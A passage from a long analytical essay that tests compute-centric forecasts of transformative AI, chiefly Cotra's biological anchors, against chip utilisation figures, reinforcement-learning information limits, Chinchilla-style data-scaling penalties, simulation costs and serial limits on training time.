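The disagreement is partly about what counts as a change of method. Yudkowsky set a low threshold in his 2021 dialogue, writing that even a relatively small shift within deep learning would invalidate Cotra's calculation if it cut costs by more than half every two years. He gave improved mixture-of-experts methods as an example, though he didn't expect them to succeed. DeepSeek later used such methods, along with two other changes to the transformer, to train a model that outperformed Meta's Llama 3 with a tenth of the compute. Reasoning models also count as a change of method by Yudkowsky's standard.

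But ordinary progress at threefold a year also qualifies, since it cuts the requirement ninefold in two years. The threshold can't distinguish a paradigm shift from a wrong value for one input, and correcting the input is enough to repair the forecast in the second case. Some stricter tests would separate them:

- The new method's advantage changes with scale, so no single factor converts the old requirement into the new one.
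- The old method levels off below the new method's performance, so that no amount of compute would close the gap.
- Performance comes to depend on an input that the requirement leaves out.
- The gain falls outside a range that forecasters published beforehand.

The transformer meets the condition on scale if the extrapolation from small models is right. Yudkowsky is probably right that the methods of 2006 would fail to reach AlphaGo's level at any scale, but the retraining studies don't test this, since they cover only images and text. Reasoning models meet the condition about a missing input, because a developer can now reach the same performance with different combinations of training and test-time compute. A requirement in training FLOP is therefore incomplete unless it also specifies how much compute the model may use on each answer. A compute-centric model could include test-time compute,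 but Cotra's doesn't.

Testing whether the advantage of reasoning models grows with scale would be much harder than comparing an LSTM with a transformer. Developers publish little about the compute they use after pretraining. Forethought adds that reasoning training comes after a long series of steps that an experimenter would have to hold fixed. Reasoning training probably helps most on problems unlike those used in training, and researchers have no agreed way to measure that.

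## Measurements of how much one FLOP differs from another

Two training runs that use the same method and the same number of FLOPs can still differ in cost and in how much the models learn. Engineers can measure many of these differences directly, so critics have better data here than in the arguments about brains and evolution. The differences matter for a forecast if they are large enough, or change fast enough, to change the predicted date.

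### Peak speed and achieved speed

A chip's advertised speed is a maximum that few programs reach. NVIDIA lists its H100, a chip widely used to train AI, at 1,979 × 10^12 FLOP/s for 16-bit numbers. That figure assumes the numbers contain a regular pattern of zeros that the chip can skip. Without the pattern, the peak is half that, 989 × 10^12. *All About Rooflines*, a chapter of Google DeepMind's 2025 online textbook *How To Scale Your Model*, reports that H100s usually reach only 80–85% of the lower figure. *LLMQ* (2025) timed one large matrix multiplication, the operation that makes up most of a neural network's work, on several other chips. One reached about 75% of its advertised peak and another 108%.

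Training runs are less efficient than a single multiplication because chips wait for data, for one another and for repairs. Engineers measure the loss with model FLOP utilisation:

Utilisation = (tokens processed per second × FLOP per token) / peak FLOP/s

Training takes about six FLOP per parameter for each token (a word or part of a word). Two are the multiplication and addition used when the model makes a prediction, and about four are used to calculate how to adjust the parameter. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) recommends aiming for utilisation above 40%.

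Measured utilisation varies widely. *Deep Ignorance* (2025) reports 56% for its models on H100s. *Instant GPU Efficiency Visibility at Fleet Scale* (Pedersen, Ahn and colleagues, 2026) found an average of about 20% across large internal clusters at NVIDIA, although only about a fifth of the workloads reported a figure. Some of those figures were also wrong. For one job on 288 chips, software put utilisation at 54%, but hardware counters showed 26%, because the software's formula didn't fit the model's design.

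The AI company Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) gives an unusually full account of one large training run. Pretraining (learning to predict the next token of existing text) used 21% of the chips' peak FLOP rate when it ran steadily, and 18% once slow periods after restarts were included. Only 77% of the run's 21.9 days went into progress that the final model kept, so useful computation was about 14% of peak (18% × 77%).

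A direct count gives nearly the same answer. Beam uses 23.4 billion parameters for each token and trained on 23.8 trillion tokens, so pretraining took about 6 × (23.4 × 10^9) × (23.8 × 10^12) ≈ 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP. At peak speed, the 6,144 chips could have performed 2.6 × 10^25 FLOP in the same period. A forecaster who knew only the number of chips and the duration and assumed 40% utilisation would overestimate Beam's training compute about threefold.

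### Precision, memory and links between chips

Chips work faster on numbers with fewer bits, but less accurately. Not counting the speedup from skipping zeros, the H100's peak is 989 × 10^12 FLOP/s at 16 bits and twice that at 8 bits. A reader can't tell from a FLOP total which precision the developer used. Reflection pretrained Beam mostly at 16 bits, but kept 32 bits for calculations where rounding errors could have made training unstable. A shift to fewer bits will look like cheaper compute in a price trend. Forecasters shouldn't extrapolate that part of the trend for long, because developers can halve 8 bits only three times before reaching one bit.

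A chip also has to fetch the numbers it works on. The H100 can read 3.35 × 10^12 bytes a second from its memory, so to stay busy it needs

(989 × 10^12) / (3.35 × 10^12) ≈ 295 operations per byte

Generating text for a single user takes about one FLOP per byte read from memory, because each 16-bit parameter takes up two bytes and is used for one multiplication and one addition per token. An H100 can perform about 295 FLOP in the time it takes to read one byte, so it runs at about 0.3% of its peak. For example, a model with 30 billion parameters occupies 60 of the H100's 80 gigabytes. For each token, the chip spends about 18 milliseconds reading parameters and 0.06 milliseconds doing arithmetic.

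Serving many people at once uses more of the chip's arithmetic capacity, because the chip can read each parameter once and use it for all of them. An H100 needs a batch of about 295 tokens to keep its arithmetic units busy. Lower precision barely changes this threshold, since halving the bits per number halves the data to read but also doubles the speed of the arithmetic. NVIDIA recommends larger batches to developers who want the most text per chip, but those who want the fastest replies have to keep batches small and leave most of the arithmetic units idle. Batching also doesn't reduce the reading of data specific to each user, such as the model's stored record of a conversation. Training processes thousands of tokens together, so it leaves far less of the chip idle.

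Large training runs also have to send data between chips. In Reflection's cluster, each chip could exchange 1.8 × 10^12 bytes a second with others in the same rack, but less than a tenth of that with chips in other racks. Developers who split a model into four successive stages can lose 15–25% of their chips' time to waiting, by the estimate in *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI*, and a job on 512 chips can run two to three times slower if the scheduler scatters it across the network. Larger models need more of this splitting, so utilisation tends to fall as they grow. (Delays between chips also limit how quickly a run can finish, which is a separate problem.)

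Beam is a mixture-of-experts model, so it uses only some of its 501 billion parameters for each token. A dense model of the same size, which uses every parameter for every token, would have needed 21 times as much compute to train on the same text. Beam's FLOP total matches that of a dense model with 23.4 billion parameters, but the two would need very different hardware. At 16 bits, the smaller model's parameters fit on one H100, while Beam's need at least 13.

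Most of Beam's layers send each token to 8 of 256 experts. If the tokens spread evenly, each expert receives one in 32, so an H100 would need a batch of about 9,400 tokens, instead of 295, to stay busy. The tokens must also travel to the chips that hold their experts. Benchmarks in *Piper* (2026) show that this exchange slows sharply once it involves more than one machine. Reflection avoided the slowest links by keeping each group of experts inside a rack, but a developer without such racks would get less from the same FLOP.

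### How much a model learns from each FLOP

Developers now divide their compute among pretraining, reinforcement learning and answering questions. Toby Ord, a researcher at Oxford, estimated how much information a model can receive from the first two in the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (2025). (RL is reinforcement learning.)

In pretraining, a model learns from every token. A choice among 50,000 to 100,000 possible tokens carries at most about 16 bits of information, but a partly trained model can already predict much of the text, which leaves about 3 bits per token. In reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers, the model writes a long chain of reasoning and then learns only whether it succeeded, which is at most one bit. That works out to at most 0.0001 bits per token for a chain of 10,000 tokens, and 0.000001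 for a longer task that takes a million. Ord's overall range for the gap is 1,000-fold to 1,000,000-fold, the same range Cotra's defender used in the debate about reasoning models.

Even one bit is generous. A pass or fail carries a full bit only when the model succeeds half the time. For a success rate *p*, the average information is

−*p* log₂ *p* − (1 − *p*) log₂(1 − *p*)

which falls to 0.08 bits at *p* = 0.99. So it gets harder to learn from a task as the model becomes reliable at it.

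Reflection trained Beam with reinforcement learning on about 10,500 chips for four weeks, roughly twice the chip time of pretraining. About four-fifths of those chips were generating attempts, and the model made over 100 million. If each attempt was worth one bit, Beam received about 10^8 bits from reinforcement learning, compared with 7 × 10^13 from pretraining at Ord's 3 bits per token. Yet Reflection reports that Beam's abilities kept improving as this training continued, with no sign of a plateau. If this developer's account of its own model is even roughly right, some bits are worth vastly more than others, so these counts need to be interpreted with care.

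Ord acknowledges that his figures are upper limits on what a model could learn, that developers can give partial credit, and that knowing whether an attempt succeeded is more useful than knowing the exact wording of a hasty internet comment. He suspects the main drawback is that models improve on the tasks they practise and much less on others. That would matter for transformative AI, which has to be useful across the economy.

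Ord's other estimate, in *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?*, compares reinforcement learning with test-time compute, the compute a model uses to answer a question. He concluded that it typically takes 10,000 times more reinforcement learning compute to match the gain from 100 times more test-time compute. He based this on OpenAI's published charts for o1, its first reasoning model. On a mathematics test, a hundredfold increase in test-time compute raised the score from about 20% to 80%, while a hundredfold increase in reinforcement learning compute raised it only from about 33% to 66%. He found the ratio broadly consistent with later models.

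Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) replies that the data are too limited to establish a firm ratio. OpenAI removed the numbers from the compute axis, and the charts contain few points. In another group's experiments, at much smaller scale, one reinforcement learning method improved more than twice as fast with compute as another, so the ratio may be specific to OpenAI's early methods. Epoch AI also argues that the cost of answering falls quickly. In April 2025, a model needed about 43 million tokens to score 27% on FrontierMath, a set of hard mathematics problems. By December, a newer model needed about 5 million, at a third of the cost.

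Epoch AI agrees with Ord that when a model can already do a task with enough test-time compute, using more of it is often a more efficient way to improve performance than reinforcement learning. But Epoch adds that reinforcement learning can also make a model capable of tasks it couldn't do before with any amount of test-time compute. On those tasks, there is no exchange rate between reinforcement learning FLOP and test-time FLOP.

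### The brain's FLOP

Cotra's figure for the brain drew on a colleague's report, *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* (Carlsmith, 2020). Carlsmith consulted more than 30 experts and compared several methods. He gave most weight to estimates of the computation needed to model the brain's mechanisms in enough detail to reproduce what it can do, which suggested 10^13 to 10^17 FLOP/s. He gave less weight to scaling up from one region, as Moravec had done with the retina, and used the brain's energy budget to set an upper limit. He thought it more likely than not that 10^15 FLOP/s would be enough to match the brain with the right software, and less than 10% likely that more than 10^21 would be required.

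The neural network anchors in Cotra's model widen the range. In the lifetime anchor, a range of four orders of magnitude in the brain's speed produces the same range in the compute requirement. In the neural network anchors, a faster brain implies a model with more parameters, which needs more training examples. With α at 0.8, the requirement varies with the brain's speed to the power of 1.8, so the range grows to about seven orders of magnitude. Cotra used a spread of values for the brain's speed, so her forecast already includes some of this uncertainty.

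Carlsmith calls the focus on FLOP/s a key limitation of his work, since a machine also needs enough memory and fast enough access to it. On arithmetic alone, one H100 at peak speed matches his central figure. But the neuroscientist Eugene Izhikevich couldn't store the 10,000 terabytes of connection strengths for his brain simulation, and had to regenerate the anatomy at every time step. Similarly, Cotra's typical model would need the arithmetic of about ten H100s to run at human speed, but its 3 × 10^14 parameters would fill the memory of 7,500. A developer able to train such a model would own far more chips than that, so memory would mainly raise the cost of using it.

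In *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines*, Yudkowsky argues that a machine that can do 1,000 operations one after another can imitate one that does 1,000 at once, but that the reverse isn't true in general. For example, if each step depends on the result of the one before, extra processors don't help. Neurons rarely fire more than 200 times a second, and by a rule of thumb in neuroscience, the brain completes any quick act of perception in at most 100 successive steps. The brain may therefore use enormous numbers of parallel operations on problems that a fast serial machine could solve with few operations. Yudkowsky also points to a difference in precision, since adding 16986 and 11398 exactly would take more synapses than transistors.

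The asymmetry is real, but it shows only that some design could need fewer operations than the brain, not how many fewer. Today's AI chips also make poor use of it, because they get most of their speed by working in parallel. Beam passes each token through 52 layers, each with a few successive steps, which isn't far from the brain's hundred steps. A model can take more steps by writing a longer chain of reasoning, but generating that chain for one user leaves an H100 99.7% idle.

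### The hardware lottery

Some methods fit existing chips better than others. In *The Hardware Lottery*, Sara Hooker (2020) argued that an idea can beat its rivals because it happens to suit the hardware and software of its time. She warned that specialised chips make it more expensive to explore other research directions.

Each processing block in an H100 can perform 4,096 operations per cycle in its matrix-multiplication units but only 256 in its general-purpose units, as Pedersen and colleagues note. Across recent generations of chips, the specialised units have sped up much more than the general-purpose ones. A forecaster's curve for FLOP per dollar therefore describes the price of matrix multiplication, and compute has become cheaper more slowly for methods that can't use it.

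Available software also influences smaller design choices. Early versions of Beam used attention components of width 256, but Reflection found a fault in how a standard program handled that width on its new chips. Reflection switched to 128, which more software supported, and saw no loss of quality. Developers of an unfamiliar method would first have to write much of that software. *Beyond Moore's Law* (2025) raises the possibility that the industry will keep optimising chips for transformers and neglect alternatives, such as text diffusion, that might prove better in the long run.

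Researchers can in turn influence the hardware. *First Tragedy, then Parse* (2023) recommends developing algorithms for expected chips before manufacturers release them, which also gives manufacturers a market to build for. If that works, the hardware lottery delays a good method but doesn't block it permanently. The delay still makes compute-centric forecasts less vulnerable to a paradigm shift, because a method that needs far fewer FLOP won't bring transformative AI much closer if nobody can run it cheaply.

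### What these differences do to a forecast

Defenders of compute-centric models can answer, as in the first section's worked example, that exponential growth soon makes up for an error of a constant factor. Yudkowsky's imagined Moravec gives this reply, saying that two tenfold errors in the same direction would shift his date by only about seven years. If effective compute grows tenfold a year, which is close to the recently measured rate, each tenfold error shifts the forecast by only one year.

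The table applies this to each difference above to show how far the date would move if a forecaster confused the two quantities and the ratio between them stayed constant.

| Quantities confused | Ratio | Years at tenfold annual growth | Years at 3.6-fold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advertised H100 peak, with and without skipped zeros | 2 | 0.3 | 0.5 |
| Utilisation of 56% and 18% | 3 | 0.5 | 0.9 |
| Matrix units and general-purpose units | 16 | 1.2 | 2.2 |
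| Beam's total parameters and those it uses per token | 21 | 1.3 | 2.4 |
| An H100 at its peak and one serving a single user | 295 | 2.5 | 4.4 |
| Carlsmith's high and low figures for the brain | 10^4 | 4 | 7.2 |
| Pretraining and reinforcement learning, at Ord's widest gap | 10^6 | 6 | 10.8 |

The defenders' answer works well for the engineering differences. It even overstates the effect of utilisation, because a constant 18% cancels out if the forecaster measures both the requirement and past growth by the FLOP that went into models. At recent growth rates, only the differences in the last two rows move the date by several years, and nobody can measure those two directly.

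The answer fails for ratios that keep growing, much as it fails for algorithms whose advantage increases with scale. The ratio of arithmetic speed to memory speed may be one such ratio. Based on the speeds in How To Scale Your Model, Google's TPU v5e has to perform about 240 operations per byte read from memory to use its full arithmetic speed, and its TPU v6e about 570. If arithmetic speed continues to grow faster than memory speed, FLOP totals will increasingly overstate what chips can do when they run models to answer questions.

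Reinforcement learning could produce a much larger drift. Ord cited a measurement that the length of tasks AI can complete was doubling every seven months. If attempts lengthened at that rate and each still yielded one bit of information, the information per FLOP would fall by a factor of 3.3 each year. Information would then grow only threefold a year if effective compute grew tenfold, and hardly at all if it grew 3.6-fold. Beam's results suggest that information in this sense is a poor measure of progress, but a forecaster who expects most future gains to come from reinforcement learning on ever longer tasks needs some estimate of this drift.

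The defenders' answer also depends on effective compute continuing to grow. Once it reaches the ceilings in Cotra's model, a developer with a tenth of what is needed will never have enough. An error that would have delayed the forecast date by one year in the 2020s then determines whether transformative AI arrives at all.

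## Data limits and their conversion into extra compute

Cotra's model accounts for training data only through the compute needed to process it, and doesn't separately forecast the supply of data. A skill that takes more examples to learn therefore requires more compute and is forecast to arrive later. Critics object that a developer might be able to afford the compute and still have no suitable data to train on. Fitted scaling laws are the best evidence on this objection, because they estimate how much extra compute is needed to make up for missing data.

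### Horizon length

The formula for Cotra's neural network anchors multiplies the number of training examples by the horizon length *H*. *H* is large when a model has to act for a long time before anyone can tell whether it did well, so the formula converts scarce feedback into a requirement for more FLOP.

A language model gets feedback on every token, so its horizon is very short. For an automated customer service agent, Cotra suggested the length of a phone call as a conservative figure. She thought the horizon was probably much shorter, since much of the skill is writing sensible English and many replies depend only on what the caller has just said. But a transformative system might need abilities that natural selection shaped over generations lasting years. She considered horizons from one subjective second to several subjective years plausible, and called the horizon length, *H*, her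 biggest source of uncertainty.

A year has about 3 × 10^7 seconds, so lengthening the horizon from a second to a year raises the compute requirement by 7.5 orders of magnitude. At 3.6-fold annual growth, that delays the forecast date by 13 or 14 years.

Dividing each anchor's median compute requirement by 10^16 FLOP, Cotra's central estimate of computation per subjective second, gives roughly how many subjective seconds of experience the anchor assumes.

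| Anchor | Median requirement (FLOP) | Implied experience |
|---|---|---|
| Short horizon | 10^31 | 30 million years |
| Medium horizon | 3 × 10^34 | 100 billion years |
| Long horizon | 10^38 | 300 trillion years |

Together, the world's 8 billion people accumulate 8 billion years of experience each year. Even if someone recorded all of it, collecting enough data would take about 12 calendar years for the medium-horizon anchor and about 40,000 for the long-horizon anchor. Cotra's formula accounts for processing this experience but not for obtaining it. She conceded that a more precise forecast would lower the probabilities somewhat, to account for the chance that datasets and environments wouldn't be ready when the compute was.

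One commenter thought data could easily be a much bigger bottleneck than compute, and that GPT-3's developers had been lucky to have a training task for which so much text already existed. Another reader replied that Cotra treats compute as the bottleneck, not as the only thing developers need. By the time a developer can spend billions of dollars on compute for a training run, it can plausibly afford to collect the data too. This answers the concern well when the data can be bought.

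### What missing data costs

In *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022), Hoffmann and colleagues trained over 400 language models to find how best to divide a fixed amount of compute between model size and data. They then built Chinchilla, which used the same compute as the earlier model Gopher but had a quarter of the parameters and four times the data. Chinchilla scored 67.6% on a broad set of exam questions, compared with Gopher's 60.0%. Two models trained with the same compute can therefore differ considerably because of how much data each was trained on.

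Their formula for a model's error, or loss, is

*L* = *E* + *A* / *N*^0.34 + *B* / *D*^0.28

where *N* is the number of parameters and *D* the number of training tokens. *E* is the error that would remain with unlimited parameters and data. The second term falls as the model grows, and the third falls as it sees more data. Training compute is about 6*ND*.

This formula gives the price of missing data. When a developer divides compute in the best way, the data term makes up 0.34 / (0.34 + 0.28), or 54.8%, of the error above *E*, and the size term makes up the other 45.2%. If only a fraction *f* of that data is available, the data term grows by a factor of *f*^(−0.28). A larger model has to make up the difference, so reaching the same loss multiplies the compute by

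*f* × [0.452 / (1 − 0.548 × *f*^(−0.28))]^(1/0.34)

With half the data, the data term rises from 54.8% to 66.6% of the original total, so the size term has to fall to 33.4%. That requires a model 2.4 times as large, trained on half as many tokens, which uses about 1.2 times the compute. With a tenth of the data, the data term alone is 104% of the original total, so no model, however large, can reach the target.

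The published constants were wrong. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, recovered 240 of the original data points from the positions and colours of dots in a chart, then refitted the formula. They found that the original fitting program had stopped too early, which Hoffmann's team confirmed, and that rounding had made the published constants less accurate. The original fit gives an optimum of about 70 tokens per parameter, although Hoffmann and colleagues trained Chinchilla on only 20. The corrected fit gives about 20, with exponents of 0.348 for size and 0.366 for data.

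*Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* (Muennighoff et al., 2023) fitted the formula to models trained on C4, a public collection of web text, and got 0.353 for both exponents. Only the exponents affect the penalty, so the three versions are easy to compare.

| Data available, as a share of the optimum | Published exponents | Corrected fit | C4 fit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.2 times the compute | 1.3 | 1.3 |
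| 20% | 6.3 | 12 | 12 |
| 15% | 41 | 950 | 840 |
| 10% | Impossible | Impossible | Impossible |
| Lowest share that can reach the target | 11.7% | 14.0% | 14.0% |

If compute grows 3.6-fold a year, a developer with half the ideal amount of data is delayed by about two months, and one with a fifth of it by about two years on the corrected fit. Below a fifth, the extra compute needed rises so steeply that exact figures mean little, and at about a seventh, no amount of compute can make up for the missing data.

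A severe data shortage may require even more compute than the corrected fit predicts. Under that fit, a developer with a fifth of the data needs a model 62 times larger, with only about 0.06 tokens per parameter. Besiroglu and colleagues excluded five runs with fewer than 0.4 tokens per parameter because the formula fits such models badly. Some of those runs had losses up to 70% higher than other models with similar compute.

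*Predicting Large Model Test Losses with a Noisy Quadratic System* (2026) also finds that the formula predicts loss poorly for models larger than those used to fit it, and that its predictions get worse as the gap in compute widens. The formula has been more reliable for dividing compute between parameters and tokens. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) explains that the two exponents are nearly equal, so the best ratio of tokens to parameters barely changes with scale.

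The best ratio of data to model size changes with the method. Diffusion language models refine a whole passage over several steps instead of writing one token after another. According to *Training Optimal Large Diffusion Language Models* (2025), they need 2.2 to 6.7 times more data than Hoffmann's formula prescribes, with correspondingly smaller models. Their scaling exponents are similar to those of ordinary language models, so the penalties for missing data should also be similar. However, developers would run short of text sooner.

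### How long the text will last

The ideal amount of training text grows roughly with the square root of compute, so a hundredfold increase in compute requires about ten times as much text. A fixed stock of text therefore falls further short of the ideal as compute grows.

The formula also implies a limit on what compute can do once the text has run out. Suppose a developer has exactly the right amount of text for its current compute and can't get any more. Even an infinitely large model trained on that text would do only as well as one trained with 50 to 56 times the current compute and enough data to match, depending on which of the three fits is used. More compute alone can therefore add the equivalent of less than two orders of magnitude, whereas the worked example in the first section needs twelve.

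In 2022, Pablo Villalobos and colleagues forecast that developers might run out of high-quality text by 2026, of low-quality text between 2030 and 2050, and of images between 2030 and 2060. They acknowledged that these dates depended on the unrealistic assumption that current trends would continue without major gains in data efficiency.

The first of those dates has arrived, and Reflection trained Beam on 23.8 trillion tokens, though a token count doesn't show how much of the text was good. Hoffmann and colleagues projected that a model with a trillion parameters would need 21.2 trillion tokens and 1.3 × 10^26 FLOP. By that projection, Beam's text would be enough for a training run with nearly 50 times the compute Reflection used for pretraining.

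Developers have this slack because they choose to train on more text than the formula recommends. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) points out that 20 tokens per parameter is best only for minimizing loss on a fixed training budget. A smaller model trained on far more text is cheaper to run afterwards. Beam was trained on about 1,000 tokens for each parameter it uses at a time. If text became scarce, developers could train larger models on the same text and accept higher running costs.

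That slack is too small for the model Cotra had in mind. At 20 tokens per parameter, her typical network of 3 × 10^14 parameters would need 6 × 10^15 tokens, about 250 times Beam's supply. Even 14% of those tokens, the lowest share that could reach the same loss, would be 35 times Beam's supply. Her own formula gives a similar total, since the short-horizon anchor implies 10^15 subjective seconds of experience, or 4 × 10^15 words at a human reading speed of about four words a second.

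These calculations extend the formula far beyond the models used to fit it, and better methods may need less data. But if her short-horizon anchor is about right, text alone probably can't supply enough data, and the model would need other kinds of experience.

### Making data with compute

The simplest way to stretch a text collection is to train on it more than once, although the formula assumes that every token is new. A developer with a tenth of the ideal data could go through it five times and process half the ideal number of tokens. This would require only about 1.3 times as much compute as training on the ideal amount of data if repeated tokens were as useful as new ones, but the target would remain out of reach if they were useless. In practice, repeated tokens are useful but less so than new ones, and the model learns less from each additional pass.

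Retrieval, which lets a model look up relevant passages as it works, also helps. Hoffmann and colleagues cite a system in which it effectively increased the number of tokens seen during training about tenfold.

Developers can also train models on AI-generated text. A reviewer of Davidson's report argued that effective compute leaves out data quality, which could get worse as generated text fills the internet. Ilia Shumailov and colleagues found in 2023 that models trained on generated text can lose the rarer parts of the original data. The reviewer compared this to photographing a photograph, where each copy adds flaws. Paying people for fresh data may not avoid the problem. Another 2023 study estimated that 33–46% of workers on a crowdsourcing site used language models to complete their tasks.

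Davidson broadly agreed with the concern about data, but thought that generated data might be better than random internet text. Before accepting this, the reviewer wanted evidence that generated examples would stay true to the real world and that a collection of them would keep the right mix of common and rare cases.

Whether a model can usefully train on its own output probably depends on whether anything outside the model checks that output. A program can run a piece of code or verify a mathematical proof, so a developer can have the model generate many attempts and use the results to train it. The checks add information that the model didn't have, which training on unchecked output can't do.

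Developers turn compute into data through reinforcement learning. Reinforcement learning took more of Beam's chip time than pretraining did, so by 2026 at least one developer was using more compute to generate and learn from experience than to train on existing text.

People still have to provide the tasks and the checkers. Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won’t prevent an intelligence explosion* says developers now improve their data mainly by augmenting good internet text, paying experts to record how they carry out tasks, and building environments for reinforcement learning. It considers whether limits on data could stop a software intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves AI software without more hardware. One objection is that AI progress has relied on exponential growth in training data, which can't continue. Forethought answers that software progress means getting the same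 capabilities from less compute and less data, so the explosion doesn't require the amount of data to grow.

That answers the worry about quantity, but Forethought accepts that such an explosion would depend on improving data quality. In Patel and Han's retraining experiments, better data contributed more than better model recipes. A forecaster who extends the trend in algorithmic progress therefore also assumes that data will keep improving, even though the model has no input for the people who produce it.

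### The cost of the environment

A simulated environment can provide experience that nobody has recorded, but it takes compute to run. Cotra's formula has no term for that compute. She assumed that running the model would account for nearly all the compute used in training, which is clearly true for text. She thought this was likely for simulated worlds too, because game-playing systems and the games they play use broadly similar amounts of computation.

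This assumption is hardest to defend for the evolution anchor, because animals evolved in a world far more complicated than a video game. A defender of the anchor estimated how much compute could go towards simulating that world. The nervous systems in Cotra's estimate perform 10^25 FLOP per second, so adding 4 × 10^24 for the environment would barely change the total. The Earth's surface is about 5 × 10^14 square metres, which leaves nearly 10^12 FLOP per second for each ten-metre square, about as much as a good graphics card provides. The compute for the whole environment would equal that of more than 60 million of the £1.2 billion weather supercomputers a critic had cited to show how expensive simulation can be.

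The allowance looks much less adequate when divided by animals instead of by area. Cotra assumed 10^21 nematodes, so each would get about 4,000 FLOP per second to simulate everything it senses and touches. Giving each one a tenth of a graphics card would raise the anchor by seven orders of magnitude, from 10^41 to 10^48 FLOP. The defender thought the worms didn't matter much and that a developer could limit detailed simulation to the places where larger animals lived. Critics replied that neighbouring squares have to interact and that the whole world must stay consistent.

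Seven extra orders of magnitude would delay this anchor by about 13 years at 3.6-fold annual growth. The delay could be longer, because Cotra's rates of algorithmic progress come from training neural networks, and nobody has shown that the compute needed to simulate physics or ecosystems falls at the same pace. Both sides in this exchange agreed that the correction barely changes the overall forecast, because the evolution anchor has only 10% of the weight. It matters more to people who use the anchor as an upper bound on the compute requirement, because an estimate that is seven orders of magnitude too low can't serve that purpose.

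The same problem affects the long-horizon anchor, which has more weight. A simulator for training a model to run a company for several years has to reproduce customers, rivals and employees well enough for what the model learns to carry over to real companies. If the simulator takes about as much compute to run as the model, the compute requirement only doubles. But if nobody knows how to build the simulator, the problem can't be expressed as additional FLOP.

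### Data without a price in compute

The reviewer of Davidson's report argued that most of what experts know has never been written down. Some of the missing data would be dangerous to collect, because a model learning a safety-critical job by trial and error would make most of its mistakes on real people. Owners of existing data may refuse to share it. The reviewer mentioned copyright lawsuits, newspapers that block collection of their articles, and strikes by actors and writers that were partly over the use of their work. Doctors' organisations could be especially effective at resisting, and healthcare makes up about 18% of the US economy.

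Developers can often overcome refusals of this kind by paying, and a compute-centric model can account for that expense. If a developer has to spend half its budget on licences and expert recordings, it can buy only half as much compute, which delays it by about half a year at 3.6-fold annual growth. Treating a data limit as a need for extra compute is also fair when a moderately larger model can make up for missing text, when a program can check the model's attempts, or when a simulator is accurate and the compute needed to run it is included.

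Converting a data limit into extra compute hides a bottleneck when more FLOP wouldn't produce the missing information. A larger model can't recover a surgeon's sense of touch from text that doesn't describe it. Finding out whether a ten-year business plan works takes ten years, however many chips are available, unless someone has a simulator accurate enough to replace the real trial.

Karnofsky accepts that suitable data and environments for some crucial tasks may be extremely hard to get, and that some tasks may not be learnable by trial and error. He also thinks 15 years might be too short to assemble what is needed, even with plenty of compute.

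Forecasters shouldn't represent the risk that an essential kind of data will be unavailable by adding FLOP to the compute requirement, because growth in compute would eventually meet a higher requirement but wouldn't reduce that risk. If there is a 30% chance that such data stays unavailable all century, regardless of how much compute is required, Cotra's probability of transformative AI before 2050 falls from 47% to 33%, and her probability before 2100 falls from 78% to 55%.

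## Limits set by time rather than by total compute

Compute-centric models leave out how long the computation takes. Some steps in training, research and physical testing can't begin until earlier ones finish, so a developer could own enough compute for transformative AI well before it could complete those steps.

### Steps that must follow one another

In each training step, the model processes a batch of text, the chips calculate how to adjust its parameters, and the next step starts from the adjusted model. Suppose a developer trains on 15 trillion tokens, with 16 million tokens in each batch and five seconds for each step. The run has about 940,000 steps and takes 54 days. With ten times as many tokens and the same batch size, it takes about 540 days. If the hardware can't complete a step in less than five seconds, more chips won't shorten the run.

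Larger batches reduce the number of steps, and the developer can spread each batch over more chips. But a batch only gives an estimate of the best adjustment, and once that estimate is fairly precise, more text barely improves it. The critical batch size marks roughly where this happens. Bergsma, Dey and colleagues (2025), in *Power Lines*, found that a standard formula for the trade-off fits language models well. If *b* is the batch size as a multiple of the critical size, reaching a given error takes

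Tokens = minimum tokens × (1 + *b*)

Steps = minimum steps × (1 + 1/*b*)

At the critical batch size, a training run needs twice the minimum number of steps and twice the minimum number of tokens. A batch ten times larger cuts the steps from 2 to 1.1 times the minimum, but raises the tokens, and therefore the compute, from 2 to 11 times the minimum. A developer can use extra compute to shorten a run up to about the critical batch size, but very little beyond it.

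Schaipp (2026), in *How to Allocate Your Tokens?*, reaches a similar conclusion by splitting the data term in Hoffmann's scaling law in two:

*L* = *E* + *A* / *N*^α + *B* / *M*^β + *C* / *K*^γ

Here *M* is the number of tokens in a batch and *K* the number of steps. The last term remains even with infinitely large batches, so processing more text per step can't fully make up for too few steps. The formula isn't fully reliable. On one collection of training runs, the fitted value of *E* was about zero, which would mean that a good enough model could predict text perfectly.

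Whether the longer run takes 540 days depends on how the usable batch size grows. Bergsma and colleagues found that the critical batch size grows with the number of training tokens raised to the power of about 0.46, regardless of model size. Schaipp compares several fitted laws for the best batch size (the one that gives the lowest error for a fixed amount of text), with powers from 0.38 to 0.69. The table applies these powers to the example, assuming that the developer buys enough chips to keep each step at five seconds.

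| How batch size grows with tokens | Batch after a tenfold increase in tokens | Duration |
|---|---|---|
| No growth | 16 million | 540 days |
| Power of 0.38 (lowest estimate for best size) | 39 million | 220 days |
| Power of 0.46 (critical size) | 46 million | 190 days |
| Power of 0.57 (Schaipp's estimate for best size) | 59 million | 150 days |
| Power of 0.69 (highest estimate for best size) | 78 million | 110 days |

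Some evidence supports the top row. In *Critical Batch Size Revisited*, Merrill, Arora and colleagues (2025) resumed training two language models from various points in their training, trying several batch sizes at each point. The critical batch size started near zero, rose quickly and levelled off at around 17 million tokens. They weren't sure whether this pattern was compatible with the growth that other researchers had found. If the plateau is permanent, training on ten times as much text won't allow a larger batch.

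Developers can still improve on current practice. Merrill and colleagues trained a model with small batches first and larger ones later, slightly improving on the original result with 43% fewer steps. Better optimisers, the algorithms that adjust the parameters, may help too. *Practical Efficiency of Muon for Pretraining* (2025) reports that Muon, a newer optimiser, has an advantage over the standard one that doesn't shrink as batches grow.

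### How fast a step can be

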